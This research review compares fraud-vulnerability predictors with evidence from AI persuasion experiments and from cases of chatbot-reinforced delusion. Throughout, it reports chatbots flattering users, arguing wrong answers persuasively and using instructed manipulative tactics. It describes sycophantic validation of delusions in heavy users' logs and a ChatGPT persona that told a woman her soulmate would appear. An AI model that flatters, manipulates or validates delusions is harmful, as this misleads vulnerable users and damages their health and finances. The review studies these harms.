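Few experiments have used measures from fraud research. So far, only a dislike of effortful thinking has reasonably good support as a predictor, and its effect is small. The experiments provide almost no evidence about loneliness or financial fragility, which matter a good deal in fraud.

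### Four experiments with an unreliable adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which used StP-II, the persuadability questionnaire from fraud research.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. In the first experiment they got about half right. An adviser then discussed five of the questions with them, for up to five minutes each, and they answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. That answer was correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

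| Experiment | Participants | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Final question | How often the adviser won the final conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% if it had always been right, 80% if right half the time, 61% if always wrong |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90%, 88% and 89% |
| 3 | 420 students, about half of whom saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation | Some did | The one they were most confidently right about | With feedback, 67% if always right and 21% if always wrong; without it, 38% and 48% |
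| 4 | 263 adults, not counting the human advisers | Yes | One they were confident about | Chatbot: 90% if always right, 55% if right half the time; human: 51% and 45% |

When people learned the right answers as they went along, they relied less on a chatbot with a bad record. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on the final conversation. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still talked students out of the correct answer they were most confident in 48% of the time. A chatbot that had always been right did so 38% of the time, but the difference isn't reliable.

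In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. Those figures include conversations where the adviser supported the participant's original answer. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%. The human advisers were other volunteers with no special knowledge of the questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, so the results don't show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert.

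People can rely on a chatbot without trusting it much. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet it still won 61% of the final conversations. They also had trouble telling whether an inaccurate adviser was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. Suspecting a motive may protect people from a con artist, but these students would find that hard to do with a chatbot.

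### What StP-II predicted

The students in the first three experiments filled in the StP-II questionnaire. Within each experiment, their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to how easily they changed their minds. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded (p = 0.005).

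That difference is real but small. If a chatbot persuades 48% of people on average, and the effect of StP-II is the same at every score, it would persuade about 54% of the highest-scoring sixth and 47% of everyone else. Feedback made a much larger difference in the third experiment, where it cut the always-wrong chatbot's success rate from 48% to 21%.

Need for cognition (enjoying effortful thinking) accounted for most of the association. Students one standard deviation lower on it were 3.9 points more likely to change their answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points further towards the chatbot's position. After correction for testing ten subscales, it was the only one that remained statistically significant, and only for confidence (p = 0.009). The result for changed answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). A liking for advertising and a lack of premeditation showed weaker links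 before the correction.

Jones and colleagues suggest that need for cognition helped because the chatbot's arguments were fluent and full of information, so resisting them took effort. Social influence, the strongest predictor of believing a scam among the BBC readers, was not a reliable predictor here, perhaps because people have little reason to go along with others in a private conversation about physics.

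Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately and confidently, but were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40). Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result mostly compares students who had studied a little physics with students who had studied none, and doesn't show that a physicist would be as easy to mislead.

Confidence in a particular answer did matter in all four experiments. Among people who started out right, the estimated chance of a chatbot changing their mind fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence protected correct beliefs more than mistaken ones, but it was not a reliable sign that a belief was correct, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A questionnaire about general traits can't measure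 how confident someone will be about a question they haven't yet asked.

The sample may make StP-II look like a weaker predictor than it is. The students came from one American university and averaged about 21 years old, so they probably varied less in how they think than the public does. They also completed the questionnaire after the conversations. A student who had just learned that the adviser had fooled them might describe themselves differently, as fraud victims might. The fourth experiment, whose participants averaged 37, did not include the questionnaire.

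### Flattery and appeals to authority

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to success when the chatbot disagreed with the person. The odds ratio for flattery was 1.55 before accounting for other tactics and 1.83 after. When the flattery came in the chatbot's first message, the ratio was 2.49.

The result for first messages is useful because later praise could be a response to someone who is already changing their mind. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so some people's opening messages might have both invited praise and shown that they were open to persuasion. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very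 persuasive.

Appeals to authority, which scammers use constantly, were linked to failure (odds ratio 0.56). But they occurred in only 6% of conversations, and the link was no longer significant when the analysis included all the tactics together. A chatbot quoting an expert on physics also has much less power over someone than a caller who claims to be from the tax office.

These results describe what chatbots did but don't show who was vulnerable to it. An experiment would have to give lonely and less lonely people the same flattery to test whether it works better on lonelier people.

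### Age and cognitive ability

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a Japanese experiment on moral judgement. The researchers asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 about two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "footbridge" dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

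Participants said whether the act was appropriate, then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their judgement, read the argument aloud and judged again. About a third reversed their judgement in each dilemma:

| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Older adults moved significantly further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma. Age is also hard to separate from experience, since 84% of the younger adults had used a language model, compared with only 12% of the older adults.

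All the participants took a full intelligence test. Older adults who reversed their judgement in the footbridge dilemma had scored lower on nine of the test's ten parts than those who didn't. Tamura and colleagues found no such difference in the switch dilemma, or among younger adults in either dilemma. If cognition made no difference, at least one of four such comparisons would still reach the same level of significance (p = 0.05) about 19% of the time, so the footbridge result is weak evidence. Nobody in the sample reported a history of dementia, so we can learn little from the experiment about serious cognitive decline, the part of the fraud evidence that looked most worrying.

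Neither trust in AI nor having used a language model predicted who reversed. In both dilemmas, people who found the choice difficult were more likely to reverse, as were less confident people in the switch dilemma. This fits the American students' results. Whether someone reverses seems to depend more on how settled their view is than on their feelings about AI.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing an argument, or that heard the same argument from a person. Some participants would probably have changed their answer anyway. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first judgement just before showing them the case against it, so some may have changed it out of politeness. Since the dilemmas have no agreed answer, a reversal doesn't mean ChatGPT misled anyone.

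### Finance, health and policy in three countries

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions of fraud by giving people a chance to commit money. They recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for or against a public policy, or for one of two invented investment funds or food supplements. The researchers instructed it either to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear, or to pursue the same hidden goal without deceiving. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

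Afterwards, people could put part of a small bonus towards their choice, for example by investing it in the fund. Compared with the cards, the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, both versions of the chatbot made people more likely to switch sides and to put bonus money towards their choice. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The health cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which may explain part of the difference between topics.

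Instructing the chatbot to use manipulative tactics often made it no more persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic with these instructions and 8.8% without them, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A chatbot discussing a policy can't plausibly threaten anyone with arrest, which may be why this result differs from the success of scams that threaten people.

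Akbulut and colleagues did find differences by country, with participants in India differing from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, but their beliefs were less likely to strengthen. Whether they look more persuadable therefore depends on whether one counts beliefs or actions, much as StP-II gave different results for believing a scam and losing money.

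These comparisons measured how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much the chatbot added beyond the cards, so attitudes to petitions or the local value of the bonus could explain some of the gap. They also compared countries and subjects, not age, income or loneliness, so they can't show whether the people most at risk of investment fraud were also the quickest to invest on the chatbot's advice.

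### Who was easier to persuade in the large trials

Large persuasion trials should be well suited to finding moderators, meaning traits that change the size of an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 of them in their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. They split participants into 49 subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45.

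Only two of the 14 moderators remained significant after correction for multiple tests. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed with the policy less than most and 3.7 points among those who agreed more than most, partly because those who agreed more had less room to increase their agreement. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue than among those who knew more (7.0 points against 5.4).

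The other 12 results measure AI's lead over human persuaders, so they don't show how persuadable people are. Suppose AI moved lonely people by 20 points and everyone else by 12, while human persuaders moved the two groups by 14 and 6. AI's lead would be six points in both cases, so loneliness would appear not to matter, even though the chatbot had moved lonely people eight points further.

An earlier trial by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), measured persuasion itself in 76,977 British adults. Conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 15.2 points. Someone's initial position on the issue may therefore predict persuasion better than most personal traits do, though again people who disagree have further to move.

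Trust in language models also made no detectable difference to persuasion in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested six possible moderators chosen in advance. Nor did familiarity with the models or the range of news people followed. The effects of political interest and of seeing the models as neutral changed direction depending on how strongly the model argued its view, and neither was statistically significant after correction. The finding on trust matches the fraud evidence, where a trusting disposition is a poor predictor of who loses money.

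None of these results tests whether financial fragility predicts persuasion, but existing data could be used to test it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides records of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The records include participants' need for cognition, trust in language models, household size and whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past year. After each conversation, participants also rated how far it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data but does not report whether any of these traits predicted how much people's opinions changed.

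The answer would be limited, partly because household size is a poor measure of loneliness, as the fraud surveys showed. More than 2,600 people registered, so the 770 who completed everything and passed the quality checks may be unusually patient. There was also no group without a chatbot, which makes it hard to distinguish easily persuaded people from those whose opinions change a lot anyway.

### What short conversations with strangers can't show

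In most of these experiments, the researchers decide who talks to the chatbot and for how long. That makes the comparison fair, but it removes one of the main ways loneliness could matter, which is by leading people to talk to chatbots more. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of leaving anyone, lonely or not, with a false belief. Someone who has 20 conversations has an 18% chance of acquiring at least one, while someone who has 100 has a 63% chance. An experiment that gave each participant one conversation would find no difference between lonely and other people, even if lonely people talked to chatbots five times as much outside the experiment.

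Affection also has little time to develop in a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust. Velez and colleagues gave people weeks with the same chatbot, but deliberately chose a subject that people weren't thinking about much.

Most of the chatbots above also had instructions to argue for a position, often against the user's own. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a language model changed people's opinions even when nobody had told it to persuade them. A trait that helps people resist a chatbot that argues against them may not help them resist one that agrees with them. For example, someone who enjoys effortful thinking may see through a bad argument against their view, but still enjoy developing a bad theory with a chatbot that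 praises it.

The people of most concern may be missing altogether, because those in the middle of a crisis are unlikely to sign up for a study on trolley problems. Even if some did, there would be too few to estimate the effect on them precisely. If 5% of 1,000 participants had recently lost their jobs, there would be 25 of them in each group of a two-group experiment. The estimated effect on them would be uncertain by about 0.55 standard deviations either way, which is more than the effect of the open conversation about basic income (0.36).

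The stakes are also far smaller than when a fraud victim transfers their savings. Someone who changes an answer about physics loses nothing by it, and the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most. Hölbling and colleagues note that some studies measure how effective people think a message is rather than whether it changes their beliefs, which may overstate its real effect.

### Which fraud predictors have held up

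In the table, "held" means the trait predicted persuasion by a chatbot in at least one of these experiments, and "failed" means researchers tested it and found no reliable link.

| Fraud predictor | Result with chatbots | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall StP-II score | Held, weakly | 3.9 points more persuasion per standard deviation among students (Jones and colleagues) |
| Low need for cognition | Held | The only StP-II subscale to survive correction, clearly so for changes in confidence |
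| Going along with others | Failed | The strongest subscale for believing scams, but not reliable with chatbots |
| Poor self-control, low premeditation | Failed | Neither subscale survived correction |
| Trusting disposition | Failed for trust in AI, untested for trust in people | No link in Tamura and colleagues or *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* |
| Lack of knowledge | Mixed | Self-rated expertise didn't protect students, but AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew the issue (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
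| Older age | Unclear | Older adults reversed more often, but p = 0.08 and few had used a language model |
| Lower cognitive ability without dementia | Held in one of two dilemmas | Only among older adults when age groups were compared separately (Tamura and colleagues) |
| Dementia | Untested | No participant in the study of older adults reported a history of it |
| Loneliness | Untested | Household size in the Italian data is a poor substitute |
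| Financial fragility | Untested | Carrillo and colleagues recorded trouble paying bills but didn't report its effect |
| Bereavement, divorce or job loss | Untested | Too few people in an ordinary sample |
| Having nobody to discuss the claim with | Untested | People answered straight after the conversation, with little chance to consult anyone |
| Excitement or agitation | Untested | No experiment above varied people's mood |
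| Earlier fraud losses | Untested | None of these studies compared past victims with other people |
| Serious mental illness | Untested | None of these studies compared people with and without it |

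## Testing fraud predictors on chatbot-reinforced delusions

People in crisis rarely volunteer for persuasion experiments, so researchers studying who develops delusions while using a chatbot mostly start with people who have already been harmed. Signs of psychosis and very heavy chatbot use stand out in this evidence, and fraud researchers have written little about either. Loneliness may well matter, but most of the evidence describes isolation that followed the chatbot use. Hardly anyone has measured financial trouble.

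### Where the cases come from

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search of hospital records. The researchers searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. That is about one in 7,700 of all the patients searched.

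A search that requires a diagnosis would miss some people whose delusions a chatbot reinforced. The man in Ontario who spent three weeks convinced of his mathematical formula would not appear unless a psychiatrist had diagnosed him with psychosis. The search would also miss a patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, after excluding duplicates and reports with too little detail. Users themselves sent 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners and friends sent the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions. Everyone who sent a report already blamed a chatbot, at least in part, and a family that attributed the same behaviour to a son's schizophrenia would have had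 little reason to send one.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages. Many of the users came from the same support group, so some people may be in both studies. Journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions.

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed people whether or not anything had gone wrong. Their 952 respondents were Americans aged 18 to 25 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 846 of them had used a chatbot or similar AI tool. The survey therefore has a proper comparison group, but it measured unusual beliefs and experiences, not illness.

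| Study | People | Age | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients | Median 27.5, range 17 to 66 | All had psychosis; 57% had been in a psychiatric hospital before |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 reports | Median 35, middle half 27 to 45 | 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness, 5.9% an earlier psychotic disorder |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users | 30 to 55, for the four who gave their age | All showed signs of delusional thinking |
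| Buck and Maheux | 846 users | 18 to 25 | 28% scored as at elevated risk of psychosis |

The two percentages from Morrin and colleagues are too low. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so most of them didn't mention any. Among people reporting their own experience, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 8.4% a psychotic disorder.

### Psychosis risk

Buck and Maheux gave respondents a standard 21-question screening questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or fleeting hallucinations, and how distressing they were. They classed people who scored 20 or more as being at elevated risk. These people were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but 22.0% of them used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low-risk users (odds ratio 2.56, 95% interval 1.71 to 3.83).

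They were also more likely to see an AI system as a therapist (46.5%, compared with 22.0% of the low-risk group), and about half saw one as a friend.

More worryingly, 28.2% of the high scorers agreed that AI can reveal that they are a "special, unique, or powerful person", compared with 8.8% of the low scorers. Similarly, 17.0% of the high scorers agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the low scorers. Some of this gap must come from overlap between the questions, because someone who already thinks people are plotting against them will probably say so both on a screening questionnaire and when asked about AI. The survey can't show whether a chatbot introduced the belief, strengthened it or argued against it.

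A high score also means only that a clinician's assessment would be more likely than usual to find a real risk, which is far short of a diagnosis. More than a quarter of these young adults were at "elevated risk", and most of that group will presumably never have a psychotic episode.

The low-risk group matters too, because it is much bigger. It included 53 (44%) of the 121 people who thought AI could reveal how special they were, and screening for psychosis risk would have missed them.

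Bergson and colleagues made a more telling comparison, because they also had records of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI without apparent harm. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had got worse with chatbot use, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 in the comparison group (18%). The odds were about seven times as high, though with so few patients the true ratio could be anything from about 1.7 to 31. The two groups didn't differ reliably in their history of hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts.

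Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). She said people find psychosis confusing when it is starting and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will supply answers at any hour. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years has heard other explanations and may recognise the signs.

But the difference could also come from what doctors write down. A psychiatrist meeting a patient for the first time takes a full history and looks for anything that might have triggered the episode. If the psychiatrist has treated the patient for ten years, they might not record the same chatbot conversations, or might see them as one more symptom.

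Fraud research could hardly have predicted this, because most of it leaves out people with serious mental illness.

### Can a chatbot make a healthy person ill?

Some psychiatrists think that chatbots mostly worsen illness that is already there, while others point to patients who had never been psychotic before.

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but that it never came. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes chatbots as the latest technology to feature in delusions, after patients believed that the radio, the television and websites were sending them messages. However, a system that replies fluently may seem more personal than a radio.

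The Vanderbilt records seem to support the sceptics. The researchers sorted the 28 cases using categories that Torous and two colleagues had proposed:

- In 18 cases the chatbot was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating them.
- In six it was the "object", meaning that the delusion was about the AI.
- In three it was a "catalyst", which brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy.
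- One case fitted no category.

The low number of catalysts is weaker evidence than it looks. All but three of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before, so hardly any of them could have counted as previously healthy. They came from a database of psychiatric patients, which is likely to include few people with no psychiatric history. The notes may also show symptoms "existing" before the chatbot use without showing how long before, and two raters reading the same notes disagreed on about one case in six.

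Torous's experience doesn't contradict the Vanderbilt figures either. At one case per 7,700 patients, a psychiatrist who saw 1,000 patients over the same period would have about a 12% chance of seeing a case. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, mostly negative, to the New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Those seven may be among the 28, and clinicians with a striking case are the most likely to answer a journalist.

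Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe the best-documented patient on the other side, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that he had died three years earlier and that she hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect him. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy but "at the edge of something".

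Although she had no previous psychosis, she had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she was taking stimulants, according to *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025). She had also been going without sleep, and either stimulants or lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis. Her case shows that a first episode can develop during chatbot use, but nobody can say whether she would have become ill without it.

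New illness appears more common in the support-group reports. Morrin and colleagues thought 44.9% of them described a first mental illness and 11.4% the worsening of an old one. But this was one of the judgements their raters agreed on least, and relatives, who might not know about an earlier diagnosis, were almost twice as likely as users to describe a first illness.

Both sides could be right about the cases they see. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of chatbot users are prone to psychosis and ten times as likely as everyone else to develop a delusion with a chatbot. They would account for about 34% of the cases. A psychiatrist would correctly call them high-risk, and a support group would correctly report that most of its members had no such history.

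Olisaeloka and colleagues take roughly this middle position. They propose that a person's vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's tendency to agree with users and make things up. This seems reasonable but is hard to test, because almost any case would fit it.

It is also unclear how common the problem is. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's covers one week and includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT, while the hospital's covers more than three years and includes only cases that a doctor recorded. At 900 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 630,000 people.

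### Heavy use, lost sleep and mania

The 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, including the chatbot's replies, in some cases within a few months. Morrin and colleagues found "intensive" use, defined as chatbot use for most of the day or repeated sessions of eight hours or more, in 22.7% of their reports. The real share is probably higher, because they counted only people who happened to mention it.

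Hours of use are a form of exposure, so chatbots could mislead heavy users more often even if those users were no more gullible than anyone else.

But heavy use can also be a symptom. People in a manic episode sleep little, have a lot of energy and often become absorbed in grand projects, and a chatbot will go along with all of this at any hour. A quarter of the Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour had become increasingly disturbed over a week. Drugs brought on the episode. The chatbot may have contributed later, when it appeared to back up his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

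Buck and Maheux's results fit frequent short sessions better than very long ones. High scorers opened more conversations per day, but their typical session was about as long as anyone else's. Perhaps people at risk keep returning to the chatbot with a worry, and only a few talk to it all night. Self-reports of session length are also fairly unreliable.

Heavy use by itself is a poor warning sign. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it more intensively reported higher well-being on average. But people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

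Moore and colleagues used a language model to label messages in heavy users' chat logs. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' replies, though a chart caption puts the average across users at more than 70%. In 37.5% of replies, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance. The study also counted repeating back what the user had just said as sycophancy, which happened in 36.3% of replies. Most people wouldn't call a neutral summary flattery, so the total may be inflated.

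More importantly, there were no logs from unharmed users. If chatbots flatter all users about equally, the 80% figure doesn't explain why these 19 people developed delusions. It does suggest that the chatbots rarely challenged them, which matters because constant agreement can harden a belief even in a careful user.

One result from the logs resembles romance-baiting. After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as after other messages. In a scam compound this would be deliberate, but the pattern in the logs could have arisen without anyone planning it. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are enjoying a long conversation may become affectionate. At least 15 of the 19 users had expressed romantic interest in the chatbot; the paper gives the number as 15 in one place and 19 in another.

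### Age and sex

The people in these reports are much younger than the victims of large frauds. Three quarters of those in the support-group reports were 45 or younger, and the oldest of the 28 Vanderbilt patients was 66.

Young people use chatbots more, so the low age of harmed patients doesn't show that young people are easier to mislead. In the Vanderbilt data, patients harmed by chatbot use had a median age of 27.5, and patients who had used AI without harm had a median age of 29. Patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use were older, with a median age of 36.5. So among people with psychosis, age seems to be related to whether they use a chatbot, not to whether it harms them. Fraud researchers have found something similar when they show people of all ages the same scam. But the 17 unharmed patients in the Vanderbilt data are too few to rule out a moderate effect of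 age on harm.

The same comparison suggests caution about concluding that men are more vulnerable. About two thirds of the harmed patients were men, as were 55 of the 80 people in the support-group reports whose sex is known, but so were 15 of the 17 unharmed patients.

Age also bears on the argument about prior illness. Schizophrenia and related disorders usually begin between the late teens and the mid-twenties. If chatbots merely became part of illnesses that were coming anyway, most new cases should appear at about that age. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, cite emerging evidence that many of the people in reported cases are older, which would suggest that another factor is involved.

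The evidence for that is shaky. Relatives and friends described people with a median age of 38, while those who reported their own experience had a median age of 30. Partners wrote 27 of the reports, and married people tend to be older than unmarried people. Almost half of the 185 reports described no clear delusion, so the ages of the people in them can't be compared directly with those of patients having a first psychotic episode.

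Pollak and colleagues hypothesise that older people who come to believe an AI is conscious may find the change more destabilising, because they grew up with a firmer line between people and machines. Nobody has tested this hypothesis or the role of cognitive decline, the factor that looked most worrying in older fraud victims. The harmed patients at Vanderbilt were all 66 or younger, so dementia was very unlikely to show up among them.

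### Loneliness and isolation

Morrin and colleagues recorded isolation in 56.8% of reports, more than any other outcome. It appeared in 84.4% of reports by relatives and friends, but only 30.5% of reports by users. One reason may be that the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. People absorbed in a chatbot may also not notice or mind that they have withdrawn.

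The question asked about what happened after the chatbot use began, so the answers don't show how lonely anyone was beforehand. Fraud surveys have the same problem, but in chatbot cases, withdrawing from people could also be an early sign of psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had social anxiety. He had withdrawn from people and was finding coded messages in online media before he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. If his parents had filled in a form a few months later, they might have listed his isolation as an effect of the chatbot.

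*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* treats withdrawal, disturbed sleep and compulsive use as gradual changes that may come before any marked breakdown. Withdrawal is therefore a useful warning sign for friends, whether or not it is a cause.

People's reasons for using chatbots are better evidence of whether they were lonely before they started. Among those who described their own experience, 31.6% mentioned companionship and 30.5% emotional support, but 33.7% mentioned creative work or leisure, and 25.3% work or education. Many evidently first wanted help with an essay or a story.

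Of the 56 reports that mentioned relationship status, 48 described someone who was married or in a relationship. People with partners are more likely to have somebody to report on their behalf, so this isn't evidence that having a partner raises the risk. But it does suggest that, as in fraud, screening for people who live alone would miss many cases.

Companion users are the obvious group in which to look for loneliness. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, but the relationship was weak. All the personal characteristics in their model, including age and sex, explained only about 3% of the differences between users. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use Character.AI this way.

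Zhang and colleagues also found no link between the size of a person's social network and how intensively they used Character.AI. This counts against the idea that lonely people are misled more because they spend longer talking to chatbots. But network size is an imperfect measure of loneliness, and the survey included only existing users, so lonely people could still be more likely to start using the site.

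AI companionship may also make loneliness worse. Buck and Maheux cite a 2025 study by Folk and Dunn in which people who turned to AI for companionship were lonelier four months later.

Loneliness seems to affect what people want from a chatbot, and that could well make its agreement more persuasive. But none of this research measured whether lonely people acquired more false beliefs, so it is still a guess that companionship leads to delusion. Fraud research at least has surveys that link loneliness to losing money.

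### Money trouble and recent losses

The reports mention money mainly as something people lost. Of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 31 mentioned losing a job, 17 financial loss and 17 losing a home. The reports described only six people as unemployed beforehand and 47 as employed. The other 132 did not give employment status.

None of the four studies tested whether people who couldn't cover an unexpected bill were more likely to come to harm, so they aren't evidence that financially secure people are at greater risk. Interviewing the people in the studies now wouldn't settle the question, because their delusions may have caused any debt they have. Reckless spending can also be a symptom of mania.

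The content of the beliefs is weak evidence that financial need is not a major cause. If it were, we would expect many delusions about getting rich. Morrin and colleagues found that 46.1% of the reports with delusions involved a belief that AI is conscious, the most common belief and one that offers no financial reward. Religion appeared in 17.6% and a scientific discovery in 15.7%, and a single report could contain several of these. Some discoveries do promise money, and one chatbot in Moore and colleagues' logs told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

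As with money trouble, nobody has counted how many cases involve bereavement. It clearly mattered for the woman who wanted to speak to her dead brother, since it gave her both that wish and the content of her delusion. A scammer posing as a medium might have appealed to her for the same reason. But her brother had died three years earlier, so a checklist that asked about deaths in the past year would have missed her.

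### One case against the fraud checklist

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, spent about two months convinced by ChatGPT that she was about to meet her soulmate. Bond (2026) tells her story in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, using interviews and some of the chat transcripts.

Small had been using ChatGPT to outline screenplays. In spring 2025, she says, it told her without prompting that it had been with her "through lifetimes". It named itself Solara and said that she was 42,000 years old and had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives. Soon she was talking to it for ten hours a day or more. It gave her a time to meet the soulmate on a beach on 27 April. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes the soulmate as a fellow writer named Aven.

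When nobody came, Small went back to her car and asked the chatbot what had happened. It dropped its persona and apologised for leading her to believe something untrue, then became Solara again and said her soulmate wasn't ready. On 24 May she went to a Los Angeles bookstore for a second meeting, at exactly 3:14 p.m. Nobody came to that either, and she stopped believing it.

The main fraud predictors would have applied to her as follows:

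| Fraud predictor | What Bond reports | Would it have flagged her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old age or cognitive decline | She was 53 and working on scripts | No |
| Loneliness | She hoped for a wife and later spoke of the "companionship" she had felt, but she has friends | Perhaps |
| Money trouble | Nothing about debts or bills | No |
| Recent bereavement, divorce or job loss | None mentioned | No |
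| Lack of scepticism | She thought the first claims were "crazy" and repeatedly asked whether they were true | No |
| Having nobody to discuss it with | Unclear whether she told anyone before the first meeting | Unknown |
| Falling for an earlier deception | She went to a second meeting after the first one failed | Only after the first meeting |

Anyone using this list in March 2025 would probably not have identified Small as vulnerable. She had also trained as a crisis hotline counsellor, so she knew more than most people about psychological distress.

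Fraud research better explains why the promise appealed to her. The chatbot offered love and later a creative partner who would help her break into Hollywood, two things she already wanted. She told Bond that she wanted "a happy ending". People who answer fake job adverts and romance scams have similar reasons to keep going despite their doubts. Her return after the first failed meeting also resembles repeat victimisation, where the wish that drew a person in remains after the loss.

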